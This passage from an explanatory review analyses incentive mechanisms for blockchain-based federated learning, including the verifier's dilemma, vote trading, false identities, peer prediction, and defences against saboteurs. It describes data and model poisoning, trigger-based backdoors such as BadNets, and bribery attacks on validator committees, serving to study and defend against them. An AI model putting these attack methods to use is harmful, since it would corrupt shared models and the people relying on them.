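If the worker trains, the validator does better by not testing. If the validator doesn't test, the worker does better by copying. The validator then does better by testing, which makes training the better choice for the worker again. In every cell, at least one of them gains by switching, so there is no equilibrium in which each always makes the same choice.

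In the only equilibrium, the worker and the validator both choose their actions at random. The validator tests 20% of the time, which makes copying and training pay the worker equally. The worker copies 2% of the time, which gives the validator a 2% chance of earning 50 from each test, exactly covering the test's cost of 1.

In this equilibrium, the rate of copying depends on the validator's bonus for catching cheats, not on the size of the worker's deposit. If the deposit rises to 160 and the bonus stays at 50, the validator tests half as often and the worker still copies 2% of the time. Raising the bonus to 100 cuts copying to 1%.

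Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, proved a formal version of the dilemma. If verifiers report only success or failure, honest work always passes, and checking has a cost, then no payment rule can produce an equilibrium in which the worker is always honest and the verifiers always check. If everyone were honest, every correct report would be "success", so a verifier could report success without checking and earn the same pay without the cost. In this setting, penalties can therefore reduce cheating but not eliminate it.

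Federated learning doesn't fully meet these conditions because honest workers sometimes submit poor updates. If 5% of honest updates fail the test, a validator who approves everything is wrong 5% of the time even when nobody cheats. A penalty of more than 20 for each wrong verdict would then make it worth paying 1 for the test. But somebody else has to run the test to show that a verdict was wrong.

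Another solution is for the requester to submit a flawed update now and then and pay a bonus to validators who report it. Zhao and colleagues call these planted updates flags. If one update in 25 is a flag and the bonus is 50, a validator expects to earn 2 per test from flags alone, which covers the test's cost of 1. Validators must not be able to recognise flags without running the test.

Rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and post the results back to it, have the same problem. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) notes that their validators usually earn nothing for continuous checking unless there is a false result to challenge. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random tests that validators must answer correctly and on time to avoid a penalty. Its game-theoretic analysis shows that these tests can lead to an equilibrium in which all validators pay attention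 and the parties who post results are honest.

### Rewards for challengers

SettleFL, a payment protocol by Liang and colleagues, uses the same approach as rollups. In its cheaper version, the contract accepts the rewards the aggregator submits unless someone challenges them in time. The aggregator can answer a challenge with a cryptographic proof that the challenged entry was valid. If it can't, it pays the challenger a penalty.

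Liang and colleagues' theorem requires the penalty to exceed the gas cost of a challenge. In their example, the penalty is 3, the gas cost is 1 and the training reward is 2. They calculate that a participant who checks earns 2 + 3 − 1 = 4, while one who never checks earns 2. But a participant collects the penalty only if the aggregator has cheated, and in the equilibrium the aggregator is honest. With nothing to challenge, a participant who checks earns the same 2 as one who doesn't. The theorem therefore shows only that checking is no worse than not checking, and even a tiny checking cost brings back the verifier's dilemma.

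The calculation for the aggregator also leaves out any money it could divert to itself by tampering. The aggregator earns 13 if it is honest and 6 if it tampers and pays the penalty, but if it diverted 20 and nobody noticed, it would earn 29. To deter this, the probability that someone challenges it has to be at least 70%.

One challenger is enough, so each participant needs to check only occasionally. If 50 participants each independently check a round with a probability of 3%, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them will check it. But each participant would rather leave the checking to the other 49.

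The theorem treats the whole process as a single game and covers only deviations by one player. Liang and colleagues also exclude collusion between the aggregator and participants from their model. This matters because the aggregator could open a second account and challenge itself. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (2025) points out that a cheat can avoid any loss this way. In Liang and colleagues' example, the aggregator would recover the penalty of 3 through its other account and lose only the gas.

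*(Im)possibility of Incentive Design* shows that it is generally easier to design good incentives if several challengers can share the reward. Suppose an aggregator must pay a penalty of 30, which five challengers split. If the aggregator controls one of them, it gets back 6 and loses 24, while each honest challenger earns 6 and pays only 1 in gas. A penalty of 3 would be too small, because each challenger would get 0.6 and pay 1 in gas.

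In SettleFL's other version, the aggregator attaches a proof to every round's entry and the contract rejects the entry if the proof is invalid, so the protocol doesn't need challengers. This version uses more gas, and the proofs take time to compute. Neither version checks whether the rewards are fair, since the protocol takes the contribution scores as given.

### Traded votes and false identities

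Participants who judge one another can also trade votes. In the earlier example of Toyoda and colleagues' contest, the three winners had 9, 7 and 6 votes, and the worker in fourth place had 3. Four more votes would have moved that worker into the top three. If each prize is 33.3, the worker could pay up to 8.3 per vote and still profit.

A voter loses little by selling its vote, because it can vote for one update and train from another. The buyer can easily check that the seller voted as promised, since the votes are on the blockchain. A commit-and-reveal scheme doesn't prevent this check, because the votes eventually become public.

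Workers can also trade votes without money. If A judges B's update in one round and B judges A's in the next, each can vote for the other's update regardless of its quality. This can last as long as both expect more rounds, since whoever breaks the arrangement loses the other's future votes.

A worker with several accounts doesn't need to trade, but in a plain Tullock contest with one prize, the extra accounts bring no advantage if each does its own training. A worker who puts 9 units of effort into one account, against 81 from the others, wins 10% of the time. If the worker splits the 9 units equally among three accounts, each wins 3.3% of the time, for the same total of 10%.

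Using false identities becomes profitable when a contest has several prizes and each account can win only one. In the contest with ten workers and three prizes of 33.3, each worker puts in 7.8 units of effort and makes an average profit of 2.2. A worker who splits the same effort between two accounts can win two prizes, which raises its average profit to 2.7. This profit approaches 3.2 as the number of accounts grows. However, having several prizes also makes the contest less risky for honest workers.

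Careless judging makes it more profitable for a worker to split its effort among several accounts. In the version of the contest where a worker's weight is the square root of its effort, each worker puts in 4.5 units. A worker who divides this among four accounts doubles its total weight, because each account has a quarter of the effort but half of the original weight. It then wins 18% of the time instead of 10%, and its profit rises from 5.5 to 13.7.

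The neutral result also fails if accounts can share training. A worker could train once and submit slightly different copies from three accounts. If the judges treat each copy as separate work, the worker wins 25% of the time with only 9 units of effort, and its profit rises from 1 to 16.

False identities are also valuable if each account gets one vote. If one person controls 40 accounts and 60 honest validators have one each, that person will hold a majority on a committee of seven drawn uniformly at random about 28% of the time. Some committee systems weight the draw by stake, which removes the advantage of splitting a stake across accounts.

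Separate accounts aren't necessarily independent. *One Node, Two Roles* discusses rollup designs that require a proof of execution from each registered identity. It distinguishes the number of identities from what it calls execution diversity, the number of operators who independently run the computation. If one operator tests an update once and reports the result from ten accounts, the contract counts ten checks.

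### Payment without validators

Some designs avoid validators by using peer prediction, which pays participants according to how their reports agree, so nobody needs to know the right answer. Whole models are hard to compare this way because two honest workers with different data can end up with quite different parameters.

In Witt and colleagues' 2021 design, each worker trains its own model on private data, uses it to label a shared set of unlabelled images, and submits only the most likely class for each image. The contract takes the majority's answer as the label for each image. Workers then train on these labels, which lets them learn from one another's data without sharing it.

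A contract that simply paid for agreement would encourage all workers to give the same answer to every image. Witt and colleagues prevent this by paying less for common answers. If a worker's label x matches another worker's, the worker earns

1/R(x) − β

where R(x) is the share of the other workers' labels that are x, and β is a penalty. If the labels don't match, the worker loses β. The contract averages this over all the other workers who labelled the image.

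With ten equally common digits, a match pays 10 − β. A worker that guesses matches a tenth of the time, so it earns 10/10 − β = 1 − β on average and loses money if β is greater than 1. The table shows the average pay per image for several strategies when β is 2, before subtracting the cost of training.

| What workers do | Chance of a match | Pay for a match, before the penalty | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
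| Train and report honestly | 80% | 10 | 6 |
| One worker guesses while the rest are honest | 10% | 10 | −1 |
| All report 7 for every image | 100% | 1 | −1 |
| All report 0 for digits 0 to 4, and 9 for the rest | at most 100% | 2 | at most 0 |
| All report the last digit of the image's file number | 100% | 10 | 8 |

The last strategy, reporting the file number, pays the most even though it doesn't depend on the images. It is also an equilibrium, because a worker who trains while everyone else reports the file number will match them only a tenth of the time and lose money. Peer prediction rewards agreement that varies from image to image, but the contract can't distinguish agreement based on the images from agreement based on a rule the workers chose in advance.

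Workers don't necessarily need to talk to each other to reach such an equilibrium. They could all download the same free model and submit its labels, which would contain some information about the images but none about the private data that the system is meant to collect.

Witt and colleagues tested their payment rule on ten workers who trained a small network on handwritten digits and labelled a different set of digits. Workers with more accurate models or more data earned more, and every worker's model improved. Honest workers also earned more than those who guessed or merged the digits into two labels, even when a large share of the workers cheated. The experiments covered only one round and ignored the cost of training, and none of the cheating workers chose labels by a rule such as one based on the file number.

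Workers can also gain from dishonest reporting without colluding. Witt and colleagues give an example in which a worker is 80% sure that an image belongs to class a and 20% sure that it belongs to class b, but 90% of all labels are a and only 10% are b. Reporting a pays 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 on average before the penalty, and reporting b pays 0.2/0.1 = 2. The worker therefore expects to earn more by reporting the class it thinks is less likely. This can't happen if all classes are equally common.

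A March 2026 concept paper by Witt and colleagues uses another form of peer prediction, which compares workers on several tasks. The contract picks two workers at random, rewards them for agreeing on a bonus image, and subtracts the same amount if their answers to two different images match, which should only happen by coincidence. If both always answer 7, they agree both times and earn nothing. Two honest workers who are each right 90% of the time, with ten equally common classes, agree on 81% of bonus images and only 10% of mismatched pairs, so they earn 0.71 on average if each agreement counts as 1.

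Workers who base their answers on the file number would agree on every bonus image and on about 10% of mismatched pairs, so they would earn 0.9. The subtraction removes the reward for constant answers, but not for answers that follow a shared rule.

The paper acknowledges the concept's limits. The known scoring methods need full information about how the data is distributed, which no single participant has, and one also takes too much computation to run in real time. Witt and colleagues haven't built the system, so they don't know how fast it would be or what it would cost. They also leave open who would combine the workers' models, suggesting either a randomly chosen participant, whose result could stand unless someone challenges it, or a majority vote. Either way, someone would still have to check the result.

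Zhao and colleagues use peer prediction to pay verifiers for such checks. Their system plants flags at a known rate and scores each verifier by comparing its report with the others' reports. The payments, one for each combination of reports, must give a profit to a verifier who checks and reports honestly and a loss to one who reports without checking.

In a simple version with two validators, testing an update costs each validator 1, and one update in five contains a flag. If both validators report the same thing, they earn 2 each. If their reports differ, the one who reported "fine" loses 10 and the one who reported a flag loses 1. Honest validators always agree, so each makes a profit of 1. If the other validator is honest, always reporting "fine" without testing earns 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4 on average, and always reporting a flag earns 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4.

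Zhao and colleagues prove that suitable payments exist for two verifiers under certain conditions. One condition, that honest work never looks like cheating, doesn't always hold in federated learning. For larger groups, they score each verifier against every other and average the results. Their analysis allows for a small share of colluding or malicious verifiers, but not for false identities, which they leave to the blockchain's defences.

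The guarantee applies to a validator who expects most of the others to be honest. In the two-validator example, if both always report "fine" without testing, each earns 2 instead of 1, and neither gains by testing alone. The requester could break this equilibrium by revealing afterwards which updates it planted and slashing anyone who approved them. It could also post a hash of the list of planted updates before the vote, so that it can't add to the list later. But the validators would still have to trust that the updates on the list were flawed.

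## Participants who want the model to fail

Planted updates and slashing work on validators and workers who want to earn money from the mechanism. A saboteur can be as rational as any worker but gains from something outside the mechanism. A company that sells its own diagnostic model may profit if a shared one turns out badly. An extortionist could poison a model and demand payment to stop. Someone who has bet against the token workers are paid in gains if its price collapses.

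*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker trains on altered data such as images with swapped labels, from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the update directly. Either kind can lower the model's performance in general or only on one specific task. A backdoor attack does the latter, leaving the model to behave normally unless an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a small patch of pixels.

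### Rivals who train together

*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) models firms that learn together but compete for the same customers. A firm's payoff rises when its own estimate improves and when the others' estimates get worse. In the simplest version, each firm sends an estimate of the same quantity to a server, which averages them.

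A firm can add random noise to its estimate and later subtract that noise's contribution from the average, which its rivals can't do because they don't know what it added. With ten firms, noise with a variance of 100 adds 100/10² = 1 to each rival's expected squared error and nothing to the sender's. A firm always benefits from adding more noise, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in which every firm's noise is finite. *FedThief* (2025) applies the same idea to model training, with attackers who damage the shared model while keeping a better private one.

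Dorner and colleagues propose a fine proportional to the squared distance between a firm's message and the average message. The server shares the proceeds among the other firms. A firm's gain and its fine both grow with the variance of the noise it adds to its message, so honesty is an equilibrium if the rate of the fine exceeds 1/((N − 1)² − 1) for N firms, or 1/80 for ten firms.

That rate applies when a firm values one unit of its rivals' error as much as one unit of money. If it values a unit of their error at 1,000, the rate has to be 1,000 times as high, so no fixed fine is high enough for every possible motive. The same is true of the multi-round version, because the limit on the noise that a rational firm will add is proportional to how strongly its payoff depends on the others' models.

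In another version, the server charges no money and sends a noisier result to any firm whose message looks suspicious. Dorner and colleagues corrected their theorem about this version after a language model helped them try to formalise it for Lean, a proof checker. They had overlooked firms that ignore the server's result. A worse shared model doesn't hurt such a firm, so it can add as much noise as it likes to its messages.

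### How large a fine would have to be

A fine deters copying if p × (R + D) exceeds the cost that the copier saves, where p is the chance of being caught, R the expected reward and D the deposit. A saboteur who runs the normal training on altered data saves nothing, but expects an outside gain G. The fine therefore deters it only if

p × (R + D) > G

A copier can't save more than the cost of training, while nothing in the mechanism limits G.

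The worker in the copying example has an expected reward of 30 and a deposit of 65. If the check catches 80% of poisoned updates, a poisoner loses 0.8 × (30 + 65) = 76 on average. That deters someone who would gain 50 from poisoning, but not a rival who would gain 1,000. Deterring the rival takes a deposit of more than 1,220.

The required deposit is smaller if the rival gains only when the poisoned update gets through. Its expected gain is then 0.2 × 1,000 = 200, and a deposit of more than 220 is enough. In this case, a better check both raises the expected fine and lowers the expected gain.

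But honest workers must put down the same deposit, and as with copying, false alarms make a large deposit costly for them. The table uses the same 80% detection rate, adds a 5% false-alarm rate, and assumes that the saboteur collects its gain even if the check catches it.

| Deposit | Largest outside gain the fine deters | Honest worker's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | 8.5 |
| 65 | 71 | 5.25 |
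| 170 | 150 | 0 |
| 400 | 323 | −11.5 |
| 1,310 | 1,005 | −57 |

If q is the rate of false alarms, honest workers break even only if q × (R + D) is at most R − C, the reward minus the cost of training. The fine deters a saboteur only if (p − q) × (R + D) exceeds G. Putting the two together gives

G < (R − C) × (p − q)/q

which is 10 × 0.75/0.05 = 150 here. No deposit can deter a larger gain without making honest work unprofitable. The requester can raise the limit by paying more, but to deter a gain of 1,000 it would have to raise the expected reward from 30 to about 87. Cutting false alarms to 1% is probably cheaper, since that alone lifts the limit to 790.

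Even without false alarms, a deposit excludes workers who can't raise the money. An honest student with 100 tokens can't put down 170, while a company that hopes to ruin a competitor's model can borrow what it needs. Oderbolz, Marosvölgyi and Hafner (2024), in *Towards an Optimal Staking Design*, compared seven blockchains whose validators stake tokens. Ethereum's minimum of 32 ether was worth $69,931 on average from 2021 to 2023, while Cardano, Cosmos and Solana had no minimum. Their estimates indicate that severe slashing and longer lock-up periods reduce the share of tokens that people stake. Validators do different work from federated learning workers, but both must decide whether to risk a deposit.

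Blockchain designers use the same comparison of costs and gains. *Robust Restaking Networks* (2024) describes the usual test, under which a protocol counts as safe if an attack costs more than the attacker can expect to earn. Designers can estimate the cost from the stakes, but the earnings are much harder to estimate. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) defines an expensive attack without counting gains made off the chain, such as those from betting on a falling price, although these are the gains that motivate a saboteur.

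### Bribing the voters

A saboteur who can't get a bad update past the validators can try to bribe them. The odds of a dishonest committee majority were calculated for a fixed share of dishonest validators, but a bribe can raise that share.

Suppose seven validators judge a poisoned update. Each earns 5 for voting with the majority and loses a deposit of 50 for voting with the minority. A validator who expects the others to reject the update gives up 55 by accepting it, so buying four votes one by one would cost more than 220.

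Buterin (2015) described a cheaper method in *The P + epsilon Attack* and credited it to Andrew Miller. The attacker publishes a smart contract that promises 56 to every validator who votes to accept, but only if the majority rejects. The table shows what one validator earns.

| | Majority rejects | Majority accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Votes to reject** | 5 | −50 |
| **Votes to accept** | −50 + 56 = 6 | 5 |

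Accepting pays more in both columns, so a rational validator accepts regardless of its opinion of the update or what it expects the others to do. The majority therefore accepts, and the attacker owes nothing. Buterin's original version has no deposit, so the attacker only has to promise the normal reward P plus a small amount, epsilon.

The attacker must show that it could pay. At most three of the seven validators can end up in a losing minority, so the contract has to hold 3 × 56 = 168, which the attacker gets back afterwards. Drawing the committee in secret doesn't help much, because the contract can offer the money to anyone who votes the way the attacker wants.

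Buterin considered several defences. Larger deposits, which grow when the vote is close, force the attacker to lock up more money, but the attack still works. Another defence has each round's voters decide who voted correctly in the round before, so an attacker would have to corrupt every later round too. But if the attacker actually pays the bribes in one distant round, voters in the round before have a reason to go along, and so do the voters before them.

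Voters could also agree that 51% of them will reject the update and 49% will accept it, so that the update fails and the attacker has to pay. But each voter in the 51% would earn more by switching sides, so the agreement would probably collapse.

Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, studied how the terms of a bribe affect whether participants help create conflicting versions of a ledger. If the briber pays everyone who follows its instructions, following the protocol is not an equilibrium. If it pays only when the attack succeeds, everyone following the protocol and everyone taking the bribe are both equilibria. Slashing can make the protocol an equilibrium in the first case, but the equilibrium where everyone takes the bribe can survive.

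The more the attack lowers the token's price, the smaller the bribes needed to sustain that bad equilibrium. Suppose a validator has staked 50 tokens worth 1 each. Slashing would cost it 50 if it expects the attack to fail, but if it expects the attack to succeed and the price to fall by 80%, its stake will be worth only 10, so a bribe of just over 10 covers the loss. A saboteur who has bet against the token also profits from the fall. Karakostas and colleagues also mention attackers from rival ledgers, who may want to discredit a new system and take its users.

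Spreading votes among many small participants doesn't necessarily protect against bribery. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, showed that bribing a majority of Bitcoin-style miners can cost less when each miner is small, because one small miner's choice barely affects whether the attack succeeds and most of the damage falls on other people.

Validators who attack together may also escape their punishment. In *Too Late to Slash*, Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) construct an attack in which validators first use a smart contract to register that they are willing to take part. Registering isn't an offence under the standard rule, which punishes validators only for signing two conflicting blocks. The attack goes ahead only if enough validators register. They then sign the conflicting blocks, keep every slashing transaction out of the chain and withdraw their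 stakes. The attack is an equilibrium for any positive gain, however small compared with the deposits. Chung and Liu-Zhang stress that their construction is idealised and needs a very large coalition that can decide which transactions enter the chain.

A training task on a large public chain is less exposed to this, because its workers and validators don't run the chain. But the task's validators still decide whom the contract slashes, so a bribed majority can avoid being slashed. The chain itself may also be vulnerable, although Lin and colleagues, for example, treat it as reliable. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues built contracts for bribing Ethereum's validators (*Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, 2025). One buys votes for the briber's blocks, and another auctions off influence over RANDAO, Ethereum's source of random numbers. The winner of that auction could bias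 the selection of committees in a system that uses RANDAO to draw them.

### A mechanism with malicious participants

In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning*, Commey, Sarpong and colleagues (2025) try to make poisoning unprofitable. They model each round as a Bayesian game, in which players have private information. Each worker is either benevolent or malicious, and the server knows the share of malicious workers but not who they are.

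The server, which acts as both requester and validator, tests each update on 200 private examples. If the loss, a measure of the model's error, is below 2.5, the server pays the worker 10 and includes the update in the average. Otherwise it pays nothing and discards the update. Submitting an update costs a worker 2, and there is no deposit.

Commey and colleagues prove two theorems:

- **Individual rationality:** honest work is profitable if the reward exceeds the cost divided by the probability that an honest update passes. With these numbers, honest updates have to pass more than 20% of the time.
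- **Incentive compatibility:** poisoning is worse than staying out if it significantly raises the model's loss on the server's examples. A poisoned update then almost never passes, so the attacker pays 2 and gets nothing.

The second theorem doesn't cover workers who want the model to fail. Commey and colleagues describe malicious workers as wanting to degrade the model, but they give them the same payoff as honest workers, payment minus cost, which assigns no value to the damage. The theorem therefore shows only that poisoning is a bad way to earn the reward.

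If an accepted poisoned update is also worth G to the attacker, poisoning earns P × (10 + G) − 2 on average, where P is the probability that the update passes. Honest work earns about 8. With P at 1%, poisoning earns more than honest work if G exceeds 990. A rival who would otherwise stay out gains from poisoning if G exceeds only 190, because a rejected attacker loses only the cost of 2. If G has no upper limit, the theorem holds only if poisoned updates never pass.

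Some of these participants would pass the loss threshold easily. Commey and colleagues don't name their loss function, but image classifiers normally use cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, a model that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, which is below the threshold of 2.5, so a worker could submit a model that has learned nothing and still get paid. The threshold catches label-swapping because a model trained on swapped labels gives high probability to the wrong classes, which cross-entropy penalises heavily.

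Backdoors are harder to catch with a test score because they hardly affect it, and Commey and colleagues leave them to future work. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of 17 defences against 15 poisoning attacks, included a simple backdoor called BadNets. Averaged over the defences, models for recognising digits reached 94.2% accuracy under this attack, compared with 95.1% without any attack. The backdoor worked 73.3% of the time.

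Commey and colleagues tested their mechanism on 100 workers with differing data over 40 rounds. The attackers relabelled every image as the next class, so a 3 became a 4. The table compares the final accuracy under their mechanism, plain averaging, and Krum, a filter that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

| Task and share of attackers | Plain averaging | Krum | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
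| Digits, 30% | 95.3% | 85.3% | 97.0% |
| Digits, 50% | 43.5% | 81.6% | 96.7% |
| Clothing, 30% | 80.7% | 73.7% | 81.9% |
| Clothing, 50% | 35.4% | 0.3% | 80.7% |

These are good results for the test on 200 examples, but they don't show whether the payments would deter an attacker. The attackers swapped labels in every round whatever they earned, so the server would have kept out the same updates if the reward had been zero.

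The payment figures don't quite add up either. For the digits experiment with 50% attackers, the paper lists a total of about 31,200 and treats it as the server's spending. The 50 honest workers can collect at most 50 × 40 × 10 = 20,000, so either the server also paid many attackers or the total is wrong. An error seems more likely, because the total matches the average honest profit of 7.79 multiplied by all 100 workers and 40 rounds.

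### Outvoting the saboteur

Robust aggregation limits the damage from bad updates regardless of why someone sent them. In the three-worker example, worker A pulled the average up to 3.0 by returning 12 while the others returned 2.2 and 1.9. If the server takes the median instead, the new parameter is 2.2. A server can take the median of each parameter separately, or drop the most extreme values before averaging.

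As with validators' scores, the median withstands only a dishonest minority. *Fantastyc* (Boitier, Del Pozzo and colleagues, 2024), a blockchain-based system that uses such a rule, requires 2f + 1 participants per round to withstand f bad ones. When 50% of participants were attackers, Krum's accuracy on clothing was 0.3%. Random guessing would get 10% right, so the model must have learned the attackers' labels.

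Even an honest majority may not be enough if honest workers have different data. Suppose five workers return 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 5.0. The median is 2.1 whether the fifth is a saboteur or a clinic with the only records of a rare disease. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, cite a proof that no method can guarantee a useful result unless the share of bad workers satisfies

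f/n ≤ 1/(2 + B²)

where B² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ, relative to the size of their average. If they don't differ in this way, the limit is one half. It drops to a third at B² = 1 and to a tenth at B² = 8.

Even below the limit, the error that remains in the worst case is at least proportional to f/(n − (2 + B²)f). With B² = 1, increasing the share of saboteurs from 10% to 30% makes this minimum error 21 times as large.

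The SoK benchmark measured the effect. The table gives average accuracy on digits under model poisoning when workers send a single gradient step each round. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 96.9% with similar data and 93.7% with different data.

| Defence | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71.2% | 47.0% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% |
| FLAME, which groups similar updates and limits their size | 94.4% | 55.0% |
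| FLTrust, which compares updates with the server's own | 95.4% | 88.3% |

Only FLTrust averaged about 80% against model poisoning across all the settings with different data. It needs a small, clean dataset, which the server uses to train its own update. In a blockchain system, the requester would have to supply that dataset, and everyone else would have to trust it. Raj P V and colleagues also warn that defences are hard to compare across papers because researchers use different datasets, attacks and measures.

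Some blockchain systems combine filtering with payment. In *FAIR-BFL*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2022) have the miners average all the updates, group similar ones and reward the group that contains the average. Updates outside the group earn nothing, and the miners can discard them. If there are enough attackers, they can pull the average into their own group, and the filter throws out the honest updates. Within the rewarded group, the payment formula gives more to updates that are further from the average, so workers earn more by submitting updates as far from the average as they can without leaving the group.

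### Proving that the training was done

Cryptography can rule out some attacks. With a zero-knowledge proof of training, a worker commits to its data by publishing a hash, then proves that its update came from running the agreed training program on that data. Worker A could no longer invent a value of 12, because it would need a dataset from which the program computes 12.

These proofs still take a lot of computation. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving training is substantially harder than proving that someone ran a finished model, because training takes many steps that build on one another. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that Kaizen, an earlier system, takes 882 seconds to prove one training step on VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, a worker who trains for 100 steps per round would need more than 24 hours to prove them. zkLLMPoT certifies the outcome of training instead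 of each step, and handles a much larger model in less time than earlier systems need for a single step.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each worker proves only a small selection of its steps, and the party that combines the updates checks a random sample of the proofs. *OPFL* (2026) uses audits instead. Workers commit to their evidence before they learn what the auditors will check, and a committee jointly examines the evidence without seeing the private data.

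A system can also apply proofs to the aggregation, but many of the strongest filters rely on sorting or clustering, which are hard to prove. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) therefore uses a filter made only of operations that take little computation to prove. Under attack, this filter lost less accuracy than every other defence in the comparison except FLAegis, which is impractical to prove.

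Requiring participants to prove they trained properly limits the damage saboteurs can do. In the SoK benchmark, attackers who reversed the direction of their updates cut the average accuracy on digits from 95.1% to 57.9%. A proof of training would block this attack but not label swapping, which cut accuracy only to 91.5%. A proof also wouldn't stop the BadNets backdoor attack, which works through the training data too.

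As its paper acknowledges, OPFL does not prevent poisoning by a worker who faithfully runs the prescribed training on bad data. All of the attackers in Commey and colleagues' experiments did this, and each could have produced a valid proof.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* goes further by tying proofs to a list of the data's sources and licences, which a notary can record before training starts. This prevents a hospital from swapping its dataset later. But someone would have to see the hospital's X-rays to check that they are labelled correctly, and the hospital joined federated learning to avoid showing them to anyone.

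## Participants who misjudge, fail or do not calculate

Many participants behave differently than the designer predicts without meaning any harm. Some misjudge their chances, some hate losing, and some train on a phone whose battery runs out. For decades, economists have paid people to compete in laboratory experiments to study how they misjudge contests.

### How much people spend to win

In a typical Tullock contest experiment, four people get 120 tokens each and decide how many to spend on a chance to win a prize of 120 tokens. A computer draws the winner, with each person's chances proportional to their spending. In equilibrium, each person spends 22.5 tokens. The game runs for 20 or 30 rounds, often with new opponents each round. In one experiment, people spent 34.1 tokens on average, 52% more than the equilibrium amount.

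*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) collected 39 results from 30 studies like this one. The median group spent 72% more than the equilibrium amount. All but two of the studies found significant overspending, and in several the average participant lost money. The two exceptions gave participants much less money than the prize was worth, which limited how far they could overspend.

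Overspending gets worse as contests grow. The table shows an experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy with a prize of 1,000.

| Contestants | Equilibrium spending each | Actual spending each | Overspending | Total spent on the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% | 650 |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 61% | 1,208 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 230% | 2,934 |

People spent about the same however many rivals they had, although each extra rival should have made them spend less. Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in a comment also titled *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reanalysed Sheremeta's 39 results and found that overspending rises by about 20 percentage points with each additional contestant and is about 45 points higher in contests that people play only once.

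In equilibrium, everyone would spend the same amount, but some people spend almost nothing and others spend several times that. Each person's spending also changes from round to round and tends to rise after a win.

Rank-order tournaments do not show this effect. Each contestant's result is their effort plus random noise, the best result wins, and average effort in experiments is close to the prediction. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014), in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*, suggest that rising costs and noisy results may hold people back. In Toyoda and colleagues' contest, accuracy also gets more expensive to improve and voters make mistakes, so the 72% figure may be too high for it.

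### What overspending does to the ten-worker contest

In the ten-worker contest for a prize of 100, equilibrium effort is 9. If all ten overspend by 72%, each puts in about 15.5 for an expected reward of 10 and so loses about 5.5 per round. The 72% figure may be too low for ten workers, because the one experiment in Sheremeta's table with ten contestants found overspending of 196%, which would mean an effort of 26.6 and a loss of 16.6.

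The requester benefits at first, because it pays 100 and gets 155 units of training instead of 90. But a worker who calculates will leave, because no level of effort is profitable against nine rivals who put in 139 units between them. Three overspenders among the nine are enough to cause this. Rational workers therefore leave first, while those who misjudge the contest stay until they run out of money or patience.

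Experience only partly reduces overspending. In a 20-round experiment that Sheremeta describes, spending fell over time but was still well above the equilibrium at the end. If workers kept spending 72% more than the equilibrium for the number remaining, only a contest between two would be profitable, because three workers would each spend 38 to win 33 on average. Those two would give the requester 86 units of training, less than the ten rational workers would have provided, and from only two workers' data.

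### Why people overspend

One explanation for overspending in contests is that people make mistakes. Someone who chooses at random how much to spend will spend half their budget on average. Sheremeta tested this with four contestants and a prize of 120, giving some groups 60 tokens each and others 40. The equilibrium was 22.5 with either budget, but contestants spent an average of 29.3 with 60 tokens and 21.0 with 40, close to the 30 and 20 that random choices would produce. He notes that a larger budget also makes people richer, which may lead them to spend more.

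People also like to win. After 30 ordinary rounds, Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, and more than 40% of participants still paid to compete for it. Some may have paid because they thought the experimenter expected them to.

Small mistakes also cost a worker little. In the ten-worker contest, a single worker who puts in 15 units instead of 9 earns 0.63 instead of 1, so it has little reason to suspect a mistake. Workers incur losses when most of them make the same mistake.

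Another proposed explanation for overspending is that people overrate small chances of winning. This bias raises effort in large contests, but the formula Sheremeta gives puts effort in the ten-worker contest at 8.2, slightly below the equilibrium, so the bias can't explain overspending there.

### Workers who hate to lose

Risk aversion and loss aversion push the other way. Several experiments found that people who dislike risk spend less in contests. Loss aversion means that a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Cornes and Hartley added it to the Tullock contest by multiplying losses by a weight λ. With a cost of 1 per unit, equilibrium effort becomes

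x = (n − 1)V/(2n − 1 + λ(n − 1)²)

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary equilibrium. With λ = 2.25, each of the ten workers puts in 4.5 units instead of 9, so the requester gets half as much training. An experiment by Kong confirmed that more loss-averse people spend less, but even they spent more than the equilibrium amount. Loss aversion therefore helps explain why some people spend more than others, but not why they overspend.

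It may also stop people from entering at all. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people choose between gambles, measures gains and losses from a starting point, usually what the person has now. In their 1992 version, the value of a gain or loss x is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

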